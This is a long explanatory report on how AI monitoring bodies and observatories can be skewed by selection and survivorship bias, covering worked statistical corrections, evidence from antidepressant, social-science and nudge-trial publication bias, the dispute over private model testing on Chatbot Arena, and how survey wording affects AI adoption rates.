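# Designing AI monitoring bodies that avoid selection bias toward reported successes

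## What AI monitoring bodies do and where their evidence comes from

An AI monitoring body is an organisation that regularly collects and publishes evidence on the use, effects or harms of artificial intelligence. Many are called observatories. Some are government offices, some are part of international organisations or universities, and at least one of the best known is run by volunteers. They mostly publish dashboards, statistical reports and searchable lists of cases. They observe very little of this material directly and rely instead on what others report, such as firms' answers to questionnaires, project leaders' accounts of their results, newspaper coverage of accidents and laid-off workers' benefit claims. Their figures therefore leave out anyone who doesn't report.

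Governments are the main users of AI monitoring. The European Commission's *AI uptake* (2025), an overview by the Commission's in-house research service, gives three reasons for tracking: to inform policy in time, to find gaps where support might help, and to benchmark Europe's progress. The results can also affect funding. According to Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025), a law firm's summary, the Commission will draw on monitoring by its new AI Observatory when it proposes a target for public and private investment in AI. The California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) names state and federal agencies, economic forecasters and the general public as users of unemployment claims, the data behind the state's tracker of AI-related job loss. Ministers and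 forecasters usually see only the final percentage, with little indication of who is missing from it.

### The main bodies in 2026

The European Union's AI Observatory is part of the Apply AI Strategy, which the European Commission (the EU's executive) adopted in October 2025 to speed up the use of AI in industry and public services. The Commission meant to open the observatory in the second quarter of 2026. In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) still described it as upcoming, and said that it would use a method for estimating AI investment developed with the OECD. In a later notice, the Commission called it an initiative to "monitor and boost" the uptake of AI, though monitoring and boosting are rather different jobs. *MEPs propose an Observatory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news item from November, reports that members of the European Parliament want their own observatory,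 at no extra cost, to help committees assess AI laws after they pass.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI policy observatory, a website that gathers national policies and analysis. It also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which sorts media reports. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though definitions differ between bodies. A hazard is roughly an event that could have led to an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by volunteers, relies heavily on press coverage and takes submissions from anyone.

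Three newer bodies, all launched in June 2026, deal with the economy. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) has three dashboards: one tracks employment using records from the payroll company ADP, one tracks signs of AI-driven transformation in the US economy, and one collects surveys of adoption. The UK's AI Economics Institute, led by the economist Simon Johnson, is a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the technology ministry. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says the institute will supply evidence on productivity, jobs and growth and leave policy decisions to departments. California's tracker, a partnership between the state's employment department and the California Policy Lab, a University of California research centre, scores each new unemployment claim by how much of the claimant's last occupation AI could do or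 already does. The Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026) calls it an "early warning system".

### The terms, and what they look like in practice

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many of the AI projects that hospitals started in 2025 were still in use two years later. Those projects are the *population*, meaning all the cases a claim is about. The list the ministry works from is its *sampling frame*. If it uses a register of projects that received a grant, any system a hospital paid for out of its own budget is excluded before the ministry contacts anyone.

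The gap between population and frame can be wide even in good official data. Readers of California's tracker probably want to know about everyone in the state who lost a job, but the frame is people who filed for unemployment insurance. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) notes that this leaves out people who did not know they could claim, quickly found other work, left the labour force, were self-employed (including gig workers), were barred by their legal status, or had not worked long enough to qualify.

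*Selection bias* is the error that arises when the cases a body observes differ systematically from the population. For example, if a ministry writes to hospitals about their AI projects and those whose projects went well are more likely to reply, it will overestimate how many projects survived. *Survivorship bias* is selection bias that arises because failed or abandoned cases have dropped out of view. If the ministry instead visits only hospitals where an AI system is running in 2027, it will form too favorable an impression because it misses the hospitals that switched theirs off.

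A reasonable sampling choice can introduce survivorship bias. For its employment dashboard, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows a fixed set of 25,000 firms over the five years to April 2026, excluding every firm that entered or left the payroll data in that time. Without this rule, a company that switched payroll providers would look like a mass layoff. But the rule also leaves out the jobs lost when a firm goes bankrupt because its customers moved to a chatbot, which makes employment look healthier than it is, and the jobs created by a start-up founded in 2023, which makes it look worse. The fixed sample alone can't show which effect is larger. The lab states that the sample does not represent the US labour market and offers it as a source of early signals. The UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI) prospectus* lists among its research questions the effect of AI on firms' entry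 and exit, which can't be studied using only a fixed set of surviving firms.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same people or firms without the AI system or the subsidy. A law firm that bought AI software with a public grant might have bought it anyway, in which case the grant changed nothing, even if the software was good. Counterfactuals can only be estimated, and many dashboards include no estimate. The California Policy Lab tells readers to treat its tracker as "a descriptive signal, not causal evidence" of job loss from AI.

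An *indicator* is a number that a body publishes regularly as a proxy for something harder to observe. California's monthly count of claims from highly exposed occupations is a proxy for jobs lost to AI, which no form records. For October 2026, the seasonally adjusted three-month average was about 49,800 under one definition of exposure and 64,500 under another. The first definition is based on whether language models could at least halve the time an occupation's tasks take, and the second on how often people use Anthropic's model Claude for those tasks. In the September update, seasonally adjusted claims rose modestly, but the unadjusted three-month averages fell by 4.4% under the first definition and 9.1% under the second.

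Finally, *exposure* is the amount of AI use in which harm could have occurred. Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives a rate. Twenty missed tumours are alarming if an AI tool has read a thousand scans but may be reassuring if it has read ten million. Labour economists, including those behind the Stanford and California dashboards, use "exposure" to mean the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can do or is doing. Calling that "occupational exposure" is less likely to cause confusion.

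### Why selection bias is neither noise nor lying

Collecting a larger sample or preventing cheating does not remove selection bias, though people who hear that a figure is unreliable often assume that the sample was too small or that somebody cheated.

A small sample causes random error, which has no consistent direction and shrinks as cases accumulate. California's chart leaves out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are so few of them that the line fluctuates widely. More claims would steady the line, but it would still miss young people who don't file. People this age are among the most likely to lack the work history a claim requires, and graduates who have never been hired don't file because they have no job to lose.

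This worry has some basis, because payroll data show the most change among young workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by 3.8% a year in AI-exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Across all ages the gap is modest, with growth of 1.1% in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. Part of such a shift could come from firms that stop hiring beginners without laying anyone off, and a claims-based tracker would miss almost all of that part.

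Selection bias can occur without anyone lying. If every hospital that replied to the ministry told the truth, an auditor who checked the letters against hospital records would find nothing wrong. The estimate would still be too high because the ministry treated the hospitals that replied as representative of those that did not. Checking reports for accuracy is worthwhile, but reducing selection bias requires finding out about the unreported cases.

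### Three streams of evidence

Monitoring bodies receive three kinds of evidence: counts of use, reports of benefit and reports of harm. Each kind comes from different suppliers, who stand to gain or lose different things by reporting.

Counts of AI use come mostly from surveys of people and firms. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of the small and medium-sized firms and somewhat larger "mid-caps" in a European Commission survey said they already used AI or algorithmic management (software that helps managers schedule, assign or assess work). Most of these users described their use as limited and experimental. Respondents have little to gain or lose from their answers, but a manager may want the firm to look up to date, and an employee may not mention using a chatbot that the employer has forbidden.

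AI companies hold much better data on use because their servers log it, but they also have a strong interest in how it looks. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports the view of a Brussels workshop that these companies benefit from the assumption that AI in the workplace is inevitable, and not from transparency. This interest and competition both give them reasons to be selective about which data they release, though that doesn't make the data wrong. Even if companies were willing to share everything, data from any single platform would cover only part of AI use, a limit the UK government acknowledges. California's second definition of occupational exposure has this problem because it relies on use of Claude alone and misses use of other companies' products.

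The UK institute hopes to get round this by collecting data from many suppliers. It has a joint statement of collaboration with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it takes over an existing data partnership with LinkedIn. More than 20 large companies, including BT, Accenture and EDF, have also signed up to share data on how they use AI at work. Collecting from many sources helps cover what any one platform misses, but it does less to correct the bias that comes from relying on volunteers, since a firm whose AI rollout went badly has little reason to sign up.

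Some counts are a by-product of administration, and the incentives behind them often bias the evidence less. A laid-off Californian files an unemployment claim to get money, whatever they think of AI. However, claimants report their own occupations, and nobody verifies them.

Reports of benefit come from the people who run AI projects, the vendors who sell the systems and the agencies that paid for them, all of whom gain from a good result through further grants, new customers, prizes or a stronger case for their budgets. The owner of a failed project has to spend time writing up something embarrassing, and may fear for future funding. In November 2026 the European Commission held an Apply AI Summit in Brussels to showcase "European success stories" and give an award to three start-ups (*Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*). Showcasing successes is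 normal for a summit, but it becomes a problem when a monitoring body recruits its cases from the same circle and presents them as what AI typically achieves. Goodger and Wierzbicka describe a related habit of taking firms' AI spending and expectations at face value, without checking either against real adoption or economic gains.

Reports of harm reach the public lists mainly through journalists, along with victims, researchers and volunteers who submit what they find. Journalists have more reason to report a harm that is new or vivid or that involves a famous company, because it makes a better story. Victims may report to get redress or warn others, but they must first know that an AI system was involved, and job applicants screened out by software seldom find out. The company that deployed the system usually knows the most and has the most to lose, since a report could drive away customers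 and bring lawsuits or a regulator's attention.

News-based lists therefore reflect what the media covers. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the reports in the organisation's monitor into 14 themes and finds that some themes' share of coverage rises, some falls, and some fluctuates. A theme's share can fall just because coverage of another theme grew. Harms of one type can also continue at the same rate after editors lose interest in them.

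Selection bias can make AI look better or worse than it is. Project owners tend to report successes, so a collection of their reports will overstate how useful AI is. A news-based list of harms contains only failures. A chatbot that answers a medical question correctly a million times generates no entry, so anyone who treats the list as representative will think AI systems are far more dangerous than they are. The list also omits the many harms that never reach a newspaper, so using it as a complete count would underestimate total harm.

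A monitoring body that publishes both collections side by side has no reason to expect their errors to balance. The success stories leave out failed projects, the incident list leaves out uneventful uses and unreported harms, and neither records the total number of projects or uses. How far each collection misleads depends on the *reporting probability*, the chance that a case of a given kind reaches the body, and on how much that chance differs between cases that went well and those that did not.

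## How selective reporting distorts a record, and how to correct it

Suppose that hospitals, councils and firms start 1,000 AI pilots in a year, and that 300 succeed, meaning the system is still in use two years later. A monitoring body asks every owner for a report. Owners of successful pilots reply 60% of the time and owners of failed ones 10% of the time, so the body receives 180 reports of success and 70 of failure. It divides 180 by 250 and announces that 72% of AI pilots succeed, when the true share is 30%.

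| | Reported | Silent | All pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Failed | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

The body can fill in the first column and, if it knows how many pilots started, the bottom row. It can't see the other four numbers.

### How large the bias is

Write *p* for the true share of successes, *a* for the reporting probability of a success and *b* for that of a failure. Then

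$$\text{share of successes in the record} = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07), or 72%. The true ratio of successes to failures is 3 to 7, but successes are six times as likely to reach the body, so the ratio in the record is 18 to 7. This distortion depends only on the ratio *a/b*. If the two probabilities were 6% and 1%, the body would have 25 reports instead of 250, but 72% of them would still be successes.

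Very different countries can therefore produce the same record. A record can show a 72% success rate because 72% of pilots succeed and all pilots are equally likely to be reported, or because 11% succeed and successes are 20 times as likely to be reported as failures. We can't tell which is true from the 250 reports alone.

Many of the figures that monitoring bodies publish are averages, such as hours saved per week, and a more general formula covers those:

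$$\text{bias} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{reported},\ \text{outcome})}{\text{share reported}}$$

Here "reported" is 1 for a pilot that sends a report and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance of two quantities measures how much they move together, and equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The average outcome among reported pilots is the average of (reported × outcome) over all pilots, divided by the share reported. By the definition of covariance, the average of that product is the covariance of reported and outcome plus (share reported × true average). Dividing this by the share reported gives the formula, which is the true average plus the bias term.

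In the example, reported × outcome is 1 for the 180 reported successes and 0 for everyone else, so its average is 0.18. The product of the two averages is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The covariance is therefore 0.105, and dividing by 0.25 gives 0.42, the gap between 72% and 30%. If each success saves its users 10 hours a week and each failure wastes 2, the true average saving is 1.6 hours, while the average among the reports is about 6.6.

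A low response rate does not by itself bias the record, because the covariance between reporting and outcome is zero when the two are unrelated. The bias is also small when outcomes vary little, because that limits the covariance.

The formula does not include the number of reports. If the country had started 100,000 pilots, the body would have 25,000 reports and the share would still be 72%. The margin of error would shrink from about 6 points either side to about 0.6, so the body would be much more confident in a figure that is 42 points too high. Reminders may not help either. If they raise both reporting probabilities by half, to 90% and 15%, the body gets 375 reports, of which 270 are successes, and the share is still 72%. If they raise only the probability for successful pilots to 90%, the share rises to 79%. To improve the record, the body has to reach the owners of failed pilots in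 particular. If 30% of them reported instead of 10%, the share would fall to 46%.

A random sample would be far more accurate with far fewer cases. Surveying two pilots drawn at random, and getting both answers, gives a typical error of about 32 points. That error is large, but still smaller than the error from the 250 volunteered reports.

### Fields where somebody kept the full list

Normally, nobody knows which results went unreported, so the best evidence on selective reporting comes from a few fields where someone other than the publishers kept a list of every study, whether its results were good or bad.

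Drug trials show how selective publication can distort a record. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report its trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever they found. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, covering 12,564 patients, with what journals published about the same trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that, in the researchers' opinion, conveyed a positive result, and 3 were published as not positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect appeared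 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files, and the difference for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%.

The gap between 51% and 94% has two sources: missing trials and published trials misreported as successes. If journals had published the same 51 trials with honest conclusions, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive. Missing trials therefore account for roughly 22 points of the gap, and misreported trials for the other 21. Checking each article against its trial would catch the misreported trials but not the missing ones.

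Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials were published as positive, and 7 of the 15 negative trials were published as negative, compared with 4 of 37 in the older set by the update's count. Published results exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 on a standardised scale, down from 0.10 in the older set, and the exaggeration vanished when the researchers counted only doses the FDA had clearly approved. They think rules requiring companies to register trials in advance probably played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have led to it anyway.

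Some fields are less affected. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* compares 24 trials with the FDA's files in the same way and finds mixed evidence of publication bias. Four trials were unpublished, and their average effect was about half that of the published ones. Because so few were missing, the published average was only slightly too high.

Social science has a comparable list from TESS, a US programme that runs survey experiments for researchers on representative samples of Americans. Researchers compete for places and reviewers check each design before any data exist, so studies weren't abandoned simply because they were badly designed. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 249 experiments run between 2002 and 2012 and could analyse 221 of them. About 60% of studies with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those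 with mixed results and only 20% of those with null results, where the data didn't support the hypotheses. Null results made up 22% of the studies but less than 10% of the published articles, as the reporting formula predicts from those probabilities.

Franco and colleagues found that most unpublished null results never reached journal editors. Researchers didn't write up 65% of the null results, and among the studies they did write up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Of the 26 researchers who explained their decisions in detail, 15 had dropped the project because they believed that null results can't be published, though some found the result interesting. Nine had moved on to other work, and two had later published papers supporting their original hypothesis, using smaller and less representative samples. A monitoring body with an open submission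 form may therefore receive hardly any reports of failures, even if it rejects nothing.

The third list comes from government. "Nudge units" are teams that test small changes in how agencies communicate, such as a simpler letter or a reminder, so that more people get vaccinated or pay fines on time. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected every trial run by two of the largest such units in the United States, analysed 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, and compared them with nudge trials from academic journals. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the units' complete records.

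The two sets of trials tested different nudges (the academic ones more often involved contact in person, for example), so this comparison is less clean than the antidepressant one. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Their 2020 working paper gives the median size of a treatment group as 484 people in the academic trials and 10,006 in the units' trials. An estimate from 484 people can land far above the truth by luck, and if mostly the lucky ones get published, the published average is far too high. Luck has much less effect on an estimate from 10,000 people. The units' staff were selective too (the 16 trials that someone turned into academic papers included too many significant results), but this produced much less bias.

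People who learn from the published record pick up its bias. In the same working paper, forecasters, many of them researchers, guessed the average effect in the units' trials. Their median guess was 4 points, while the median among nudge practitioners was just under 2.

### Learning from survivors

Firms learn from a skewed sample of other firms, much as journal readers learn from a skewed sample of trials. They study companies that have survived, and business books mostly describe the best of those. Jerker Denrell, an organisational researcher, argued that undersampling failure misleads people about which practices work, and in particular makes risky practices look good.

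In a hypothetical group of 200 firms, half are cautious and half are bold. Each cautious firm earns 2 million a year. Each bold firm has an even chance of earning 10 million or losing 6 million, which also averages 2 million. If 50 bold firms lose money and close, anyone who studies the remaining 150 firms will find that the bold ones earn five times as much as the cautious ones, and will recommend boldness. Every figure they collect will be accurate, but their sample will leave out the bold firms that failed.

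Collecting descriptions of a few failures wouldn't entirely fix this, because people describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it ended. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2004), Denrell said it is called "visionary management" if it turns out well and "reckless behavior" if it turns out badly. A monitoring body that wants to compare bold AI projects with cautious ones therefore needs to record at the start how ambitious each project is.

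### Choosing the best of several tries

Selective reporting can happen within a single organisation. Suppose a vendor tries a scheduling tool at ten clinics. The tool saves no time at all, but each clinic's measurement is noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 hours a week. The vendor publishes the best clinic as a case study. On average, the best of ten equally good tries lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the case study will show a saving of about 3 hours, from a useless tool. The best of two lies about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. (The covariance formula gives the same answer, with a share reported of one tenth.)

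These figures assume independent tries. Similar tries give fewer chances for a lucky result. If ten results share half their variance, the expected best is about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean.

AI developers do something similar with their own models. On the public website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to score and rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions in the lead-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

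Singh and colleagues also tried this themselves. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and in March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without saying so. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company could test at once.

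The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and said that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows. It attributed the difference between the two identical copies to ordinary statistical noise. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this boost falls to zero as new votes arrive. It dismissed the much larger figures in *The Leaderboard Illusion* as the product of a simulation with an arbitrary variance.

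LMArena's objection to the simulation has merit. Singh and colleagues' summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20, and the same simulation can't produce both. For a given number of versions, the gain from picking the best is proportional to the standard deviation, so the simulated gain depends on the standard deviation chosen. The experiment with identical copies is a better guide, and there the uncertainty around each score was roughly 20 points either side. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of ten identical models would score about 16 points too high on average. That is closer to LMArena's figure than to the simulation's, but still about the size of the gap that had four other models in it.

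The argument from noise is weaker. Two identical models do differ in score only by chance, but the practice works because of those differences, since choosing the highest of several noisy scores produces a lead.

LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, which is what a good benchmark should do. This is partly right too. Suppose ten versions differ in real quality with a standard deviation of 20 points, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10. The top scorer will be about 34 points above the average version, with about 27 of those points due to real quality and 7 due to luck. Only the 7 points of luck should concern a user choosing a model. But outsiders can't do this calculation because they don't know how many versions a company tried or how much those versions differed.

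Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask instead how many hidden tries a published lead could survive before it stopped being statistically convincing. The answer depends on how alike the hidden versions are. In their scenarios, 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, so correcting for 27 independent tries is too harsh and making no correction is too lenient. They also audited 394 claims that one model beat the next one down on another ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 391 lacked statistical support even before any allowance for hidden tries. Allowing for hidden tries could change the verdict on only the other three.

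The operator, which has since shortened its name to Arena, did change its rules, though by less than the critics wanted. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), on 18 September 2025 the site began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several versions privately and withdraw them. If a model is already public, however, Arena publishes its score once testing begins.

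The label warns readers but doesn't remove the inflation. If the old votes stay in the calculation, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves it. Dropping the old votes would remove it completely, and Arena is able to do that. In July 2026 it recalculated one model's scores on several rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason for the change.

### Correcting the record

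The monitoring body has three main ways to improve on the misleading 72% from the 1,000 pilots. They differ in how much the body must assume and how much work they take.

The simplest correction is to calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. Suppose 1,000 pilots started and 250 reported results, of which 180 were successes. The success rate is 18% (180 of 1,000) if the other 750 all failed and 93% (930 of 1,000) if they all succeeded. The true rate must lie between these bounds, provided that the reports are accurate and 1,000 is the correct total. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of pilots that didn't report, here 75 percentage points. A monitoring body can't calculate the bounds without knowing how many pilots started, which is one argument for registering projects at the start.

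The range is wide, and it is even wider for quantities without natural limits. If a silent pilot might have saved or wasted up to 40 hours a week, the average could be anywhere from a loss of 28 hours to a gain of 32. These bounds accurately reflect the uncertainty in the record, but the body can narrow them with the mild assumption that successes are at least as likely to be reported as failures. The true share of successes then can't exceed the 72% in the record, so the range becomes 18% to 72%.

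A monitoring body can also use Yang and Chen's approach and ask how lopsided reporting would have to be to overturn a particular claim. Successes outnumber failures in the record by 18 to 7, so the claim that most pilots succeed fails if a success is more than about 2.6 times as likely to be reported as a failure. The studies with full lists give some idea of whether that is plausible. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials, finds that 98% of positive trials and 48% of negative ones were published, a ratio of about 2. The ratio of strong to null results was about 3 in the survey experiments and may have been nearer 10 in the academic nudge trials. Applied to the 72% success rate in the record, those ratios imply true success rates of 56%, 46% and 20%. A monitoring body with no better information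 should therefore hesitate to claim that most pilots succeed.

*Weighting* counts each report as one divided by its reporting probability, so that it also represents similar unreported cases. Each reported success counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67 pilots, and each reported failure as 1/0.1, or 10. That gives 300 successes and 700 failures, which recovers the true 30% success share. The result is exact because the example supplies the probabilities. In practice the body has to estimate them, and the result is very sensitive to those estimates. If the body believed that 20% of failures were reported, instead of 10%, it would estimate a success share of 46%.

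Knowing the total number of pilots isn't enough to determine the success rate. The weighted counts must add up to 1,000, which rules out the 20% guess because it gives only 650 pilots. But reporting probabilities of 90% for successes and 8.75% for failures also give 1,000, and imply that 20% of pilots succeeded. Probabilities of 30% and 17.5% give the same total and imply that 60% succeeded.

Weighting also assumes that every kind of case has some chance of being reported, since no weight can restore a kind that never appears, and that the reported cases of each kind resemble the unreported ones. Statisticians usually weight by known characteristics, such as hospital size, because the outcomes of unreported cases are unknown. This corrects for too many large hospitals in the record but not for owners who hide failures. If successes are six times as likely as failures to be reported in large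 and small hospitals alike, and both kinds of hospital succeed 30% of the time, the reported success rate is 72% both before and after weighting by size.

Researchers can sometimes estimate reporting probabilities from traces that selection leaves in the record. In the academic nudge trials, more than four times as many studies fell just above the conventional threshold of statistical significance as just below it. There is no reason to expect such a jump without selection, so DellaVigna and Linos took it as a sign of missing studies. In their 2020 working paper, they estimated that trials without a significant result were written up and published with a probability of only 0.1. Correcting for this cut the average effect in the journals from nearly 9 points to 3.2, with a standard error of 1.9. The corrected estimate is much closer to the 1.4 points in the complete records, but it is still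 very uncertain.

Most monitoring bodies can't copy this, because an account of a hospital's chatbot doesn't come with a significance test. Bias can also be present without leaving visible traces. One common check is to look for small trials with suspiciously large effects. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied that check by eye to published trials of 12 antidepressants and found no such pattern for any of them, although the FDA's files show that the journals had exaggerated the effect of every one.

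The remaining method is to follow up on a random sample of the silent pilots. The body draws 150 of the 750 at random and pursues each one, by phone or visit if letters don't work, until it knows what happened. Because 120 of the 750 silent pilots succeeded, about 16% of the sample, or about 24 pilots, will have succeeded. The body then weights each group's success rate by its share of all pilots. The 25% that reported had a success rate of 72%, and the 75% that were silent had a rate of about 16%, so the estimate is 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16% = 30%.

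The only chance error comes from the random selection of the 150, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points either side. The 150 phone calls therefore narrow the range from 18% to 93% down to roughly 26% to 34%, without any assumption about why people kept quiet.

The random draw is essential. Suppose that, to save effort, the body instead emails all 750 silent owners and gets 150 replies, with owners of successes again six times as likely to answer as owners of failures. The replies would cover 80 successes and 70 failures, and the recorded success rate would fall from 72% to 65%. Because the owners chose whether to reply, the same number of extra answers would close only a small part of the gap.

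Some owners in the random sample will refuse to talk, so the estimate still needs worst-case bounds, though narrower ones. If 30 of the 150 can't be reached, they represent a fifth of the silent pilots, or 150 pilots, and the estimate becomes a range 15 percentage points wide before the margin of error is added. It is usually better to draw a smaller sample and pursue every case than to draw a larger one and accept whoever answers. Owners may also exaggerate their success, so it helps to ask about something easy to check, such as whether the system is still running.

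Franco and colleagues did a full follow-up of this kind rather than sampling. They searched online, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments they had found no trace of to ask what had happened. They still couldn't establish the outcome or the publication status of 21 of the 249 studies. Even if all 21 had been published null results, the share of null results that were published would have risen from 20% to about 44%, still well below the 60% for strong results.

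## Counting who uses AI

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and 78% of American workers were employed by firms that used it. Both figures come from carefully sampled surveys that two public bodies conducted within a few weeks of each other. An adoption rate, the share of a group that uses AI, can vary by tens of percentage points depending on the group chosen and the wording of the question, but people who quote a rate seldom mention either.

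### How a statistical office makes an adoption rate

The best-documented example is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and splits them into six panels. It contacts one panel at a time, so each business hears from it every 12 weeks for a year.

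The sampling frame is nonfarm businesses with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts, so it leaves out a freelance translator who works alone with a chatbot all day. According to the Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, the bureau selects businesses by their employer tax number, so a company with several numbers can receive several questionnaires.

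The reference period is the last two weeks, so a firm that uses AI once a quarter to prepare its accounts will usually, and correctly, answer no. The definition of AI is less clear. The bureau's FAQ lists data analytics as a type of AI, which would include many spreadsheets, while the question itself gave examples such as voice recognition and virtual agents. Most respondents probably never read the longer definition and rely on their own idea of AI.

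*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all US firms but 2.2% of the survey's responses. Without weights, these firms would count for more than twice their share, and the survey would overstate AI use because they use AI more than other firms do.

The survey is also voluntary, and many businesses never reply. About 117,000 businesses answered the supplement of AI questions that the bureau ran between November 2025 and February 2026, a response rate of around 10%. If 18% of those businesses use AI, the worst-case method applied earlier to the 1,000 pilots puts the share among all the businesses asked between 2% and 92%.

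The true rate is very unlikely to be near either end, because most of this questionnaire is about sales, prices and staff, and few businesses would ignore it because of one question on AI. Replying and using AI could still be linked, since an office manager who is quick with online forms may also be quick to try a chatbot. If AI users were one and a half times as likely to reply as other firms, the true rate would be 13%. If other firms were one and a half times as likely to reply as AI users, it would be 25%. This range is wider than the sampling error, which is only about half a point either side with 20,000 responses per round.

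Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, measures AI use by firms through a yearly survey of computer use and online sales that national offices carry out. The survey covers firms with at least 10 employees and self-employed persons, as EU Reporter notes from an earlier release, and counts a firm as a user if it uses at least one AI technology, such as text analysis or speech recognition. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up 6.5 points in a year, with Denmark at 42% and Romania at 5.2%.

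National results for 2026 show much faster growth. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) puts AI use among German firms at 37%, up from 26%. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 points in a year. In Latvia, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) reports that 18.5% of firms use AI, including 62.9% of large firms and 15.3% of small ones. The total is close to the small firms' rate because most firms are small.

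In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of American firms used AI, less than half the Finnish rate. The European figures leave out small firms, but this explains almost none of the gap. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that 23.3% of American firms with one to four employees used AI in the surveys up to early October, slightly more than the 22.1% of firms with 10 to 19. Dropping every firm with fewer than 10 employees would therefore barely change the American figure. The rest of the gap comes from some mixture of greater enthusiasm for AI among Finnish firms, the two-week window and the different question, and separating these would require asking the same question in both countries.

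### What happened when the Census Bureau changed its question

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any of its business functions". EIG, a US think tank, puts the rate of AI use at 10% in September 2025 under the old wording and 17.3% in November under the new.

Very little of that jump was new use. The old series had risen 3.9 points over the year to September, about a third of a point a month, so two months of ordinary growth would have added less than one point. The change in wording accounted for more than six of the 7.3 points.

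The old question was reasonably meant to capture AI that mattered to what a firm sells and leave out tasks like drafting emails, but it puzzled people. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company doesn't make "goods" the way a factory does, and that the question didn't cover AI used in finance or customer service. The criticism was fair, though Ramp had an interest in making it because it issues corporate cards and publishes a rival index.

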